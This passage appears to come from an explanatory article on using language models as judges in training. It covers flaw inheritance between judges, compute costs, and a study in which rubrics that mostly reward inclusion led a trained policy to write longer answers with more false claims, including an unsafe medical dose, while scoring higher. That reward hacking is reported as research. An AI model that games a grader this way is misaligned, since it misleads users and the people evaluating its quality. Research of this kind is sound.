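The calculation treats the steps as independent, but Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may not be. If a model learns from a flawed judge and then judges its successor, it may pass on the flaw. The small judges that imitated the gold judge's reasoning may be an example. Similarity between judge and policy is also a risk, since Kirchner and colleagues' prover–verifier game failed when the verifier was as large as the prover.

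A capable judge also takes a lot of computation. Yan and colleagues estimate that grading with a language model takes about as much computation as writing the answers. Liu and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train each policy and another 32 to run its reasoning judge, for about 120 hours. When the judge compared answers in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time, training took roughly six times as long, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. Mahmoud and colleagues say weak judges remain common partly because of cost. A debate requires further computation for the critic and for each extra vote by the judge.

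A recent predecessor is still a better choice than a much weaker model if the developer can afford it. The programming and rubric experiments both show large gains from a better judge, although in both, the policy had not surpassed the most capable judge. When a program can compare answers, having the predecessor commit to its own answer first should also work better the more problems it can solve.

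### A perfect grader with the wrong rubric

Even a judge that made no mistakes could reward the wrong behaviour if its instructions were incomplete. Suppose a rubric for a medical question lists five facts a good answer should contain. One answer gives three of them accurately. Another gives all five but adds a false claim about a safe dose that the rubric does not penalise. A perfect judge scores the first answer 0.6 and the second 1.0. Training on these scores favours the dangerous answer, and replacing the judge would not help because the rubric would be the same.

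To separate this problem from grading errors, Mahmoud and colleagues had the same panel of three models compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge against those from the untrained model. When the panel applied the rubric, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When it judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The rubrics help to explain this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while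 the share of avoidance criteria they met fell slightly. The answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

A stronger judge reduced the damage but didn't remove it. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The policy with the strong judge had a rising HealthBench score, but this doesn't contradict the drop in quality, because HealthBench also uses rubrics, and about three-quarters of their weight is for inclusion.

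The judges without a rubric are still language models, and they may share a dislike of long answers that human readers don't have. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only once per combination of judge and subject, and they describe the link between the rubrics' structure and the falling quality as a correlation. But the change in quality went in the same direction in all four runs and for all three judges.

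Developers could give errors more weight, add criteria that penalise particular faults, or update the rubric as the policy changes. Wang and colleagues note that penalties and changing rubrics can reduce reward hacking, though they do not by themselves detect it. Mahmoud and colleagues list all three changes as future experiments. None of them can cover every fault, because a rubric's author can list the facts an answer should contain but not every false or irrelevant thing a policy might add.
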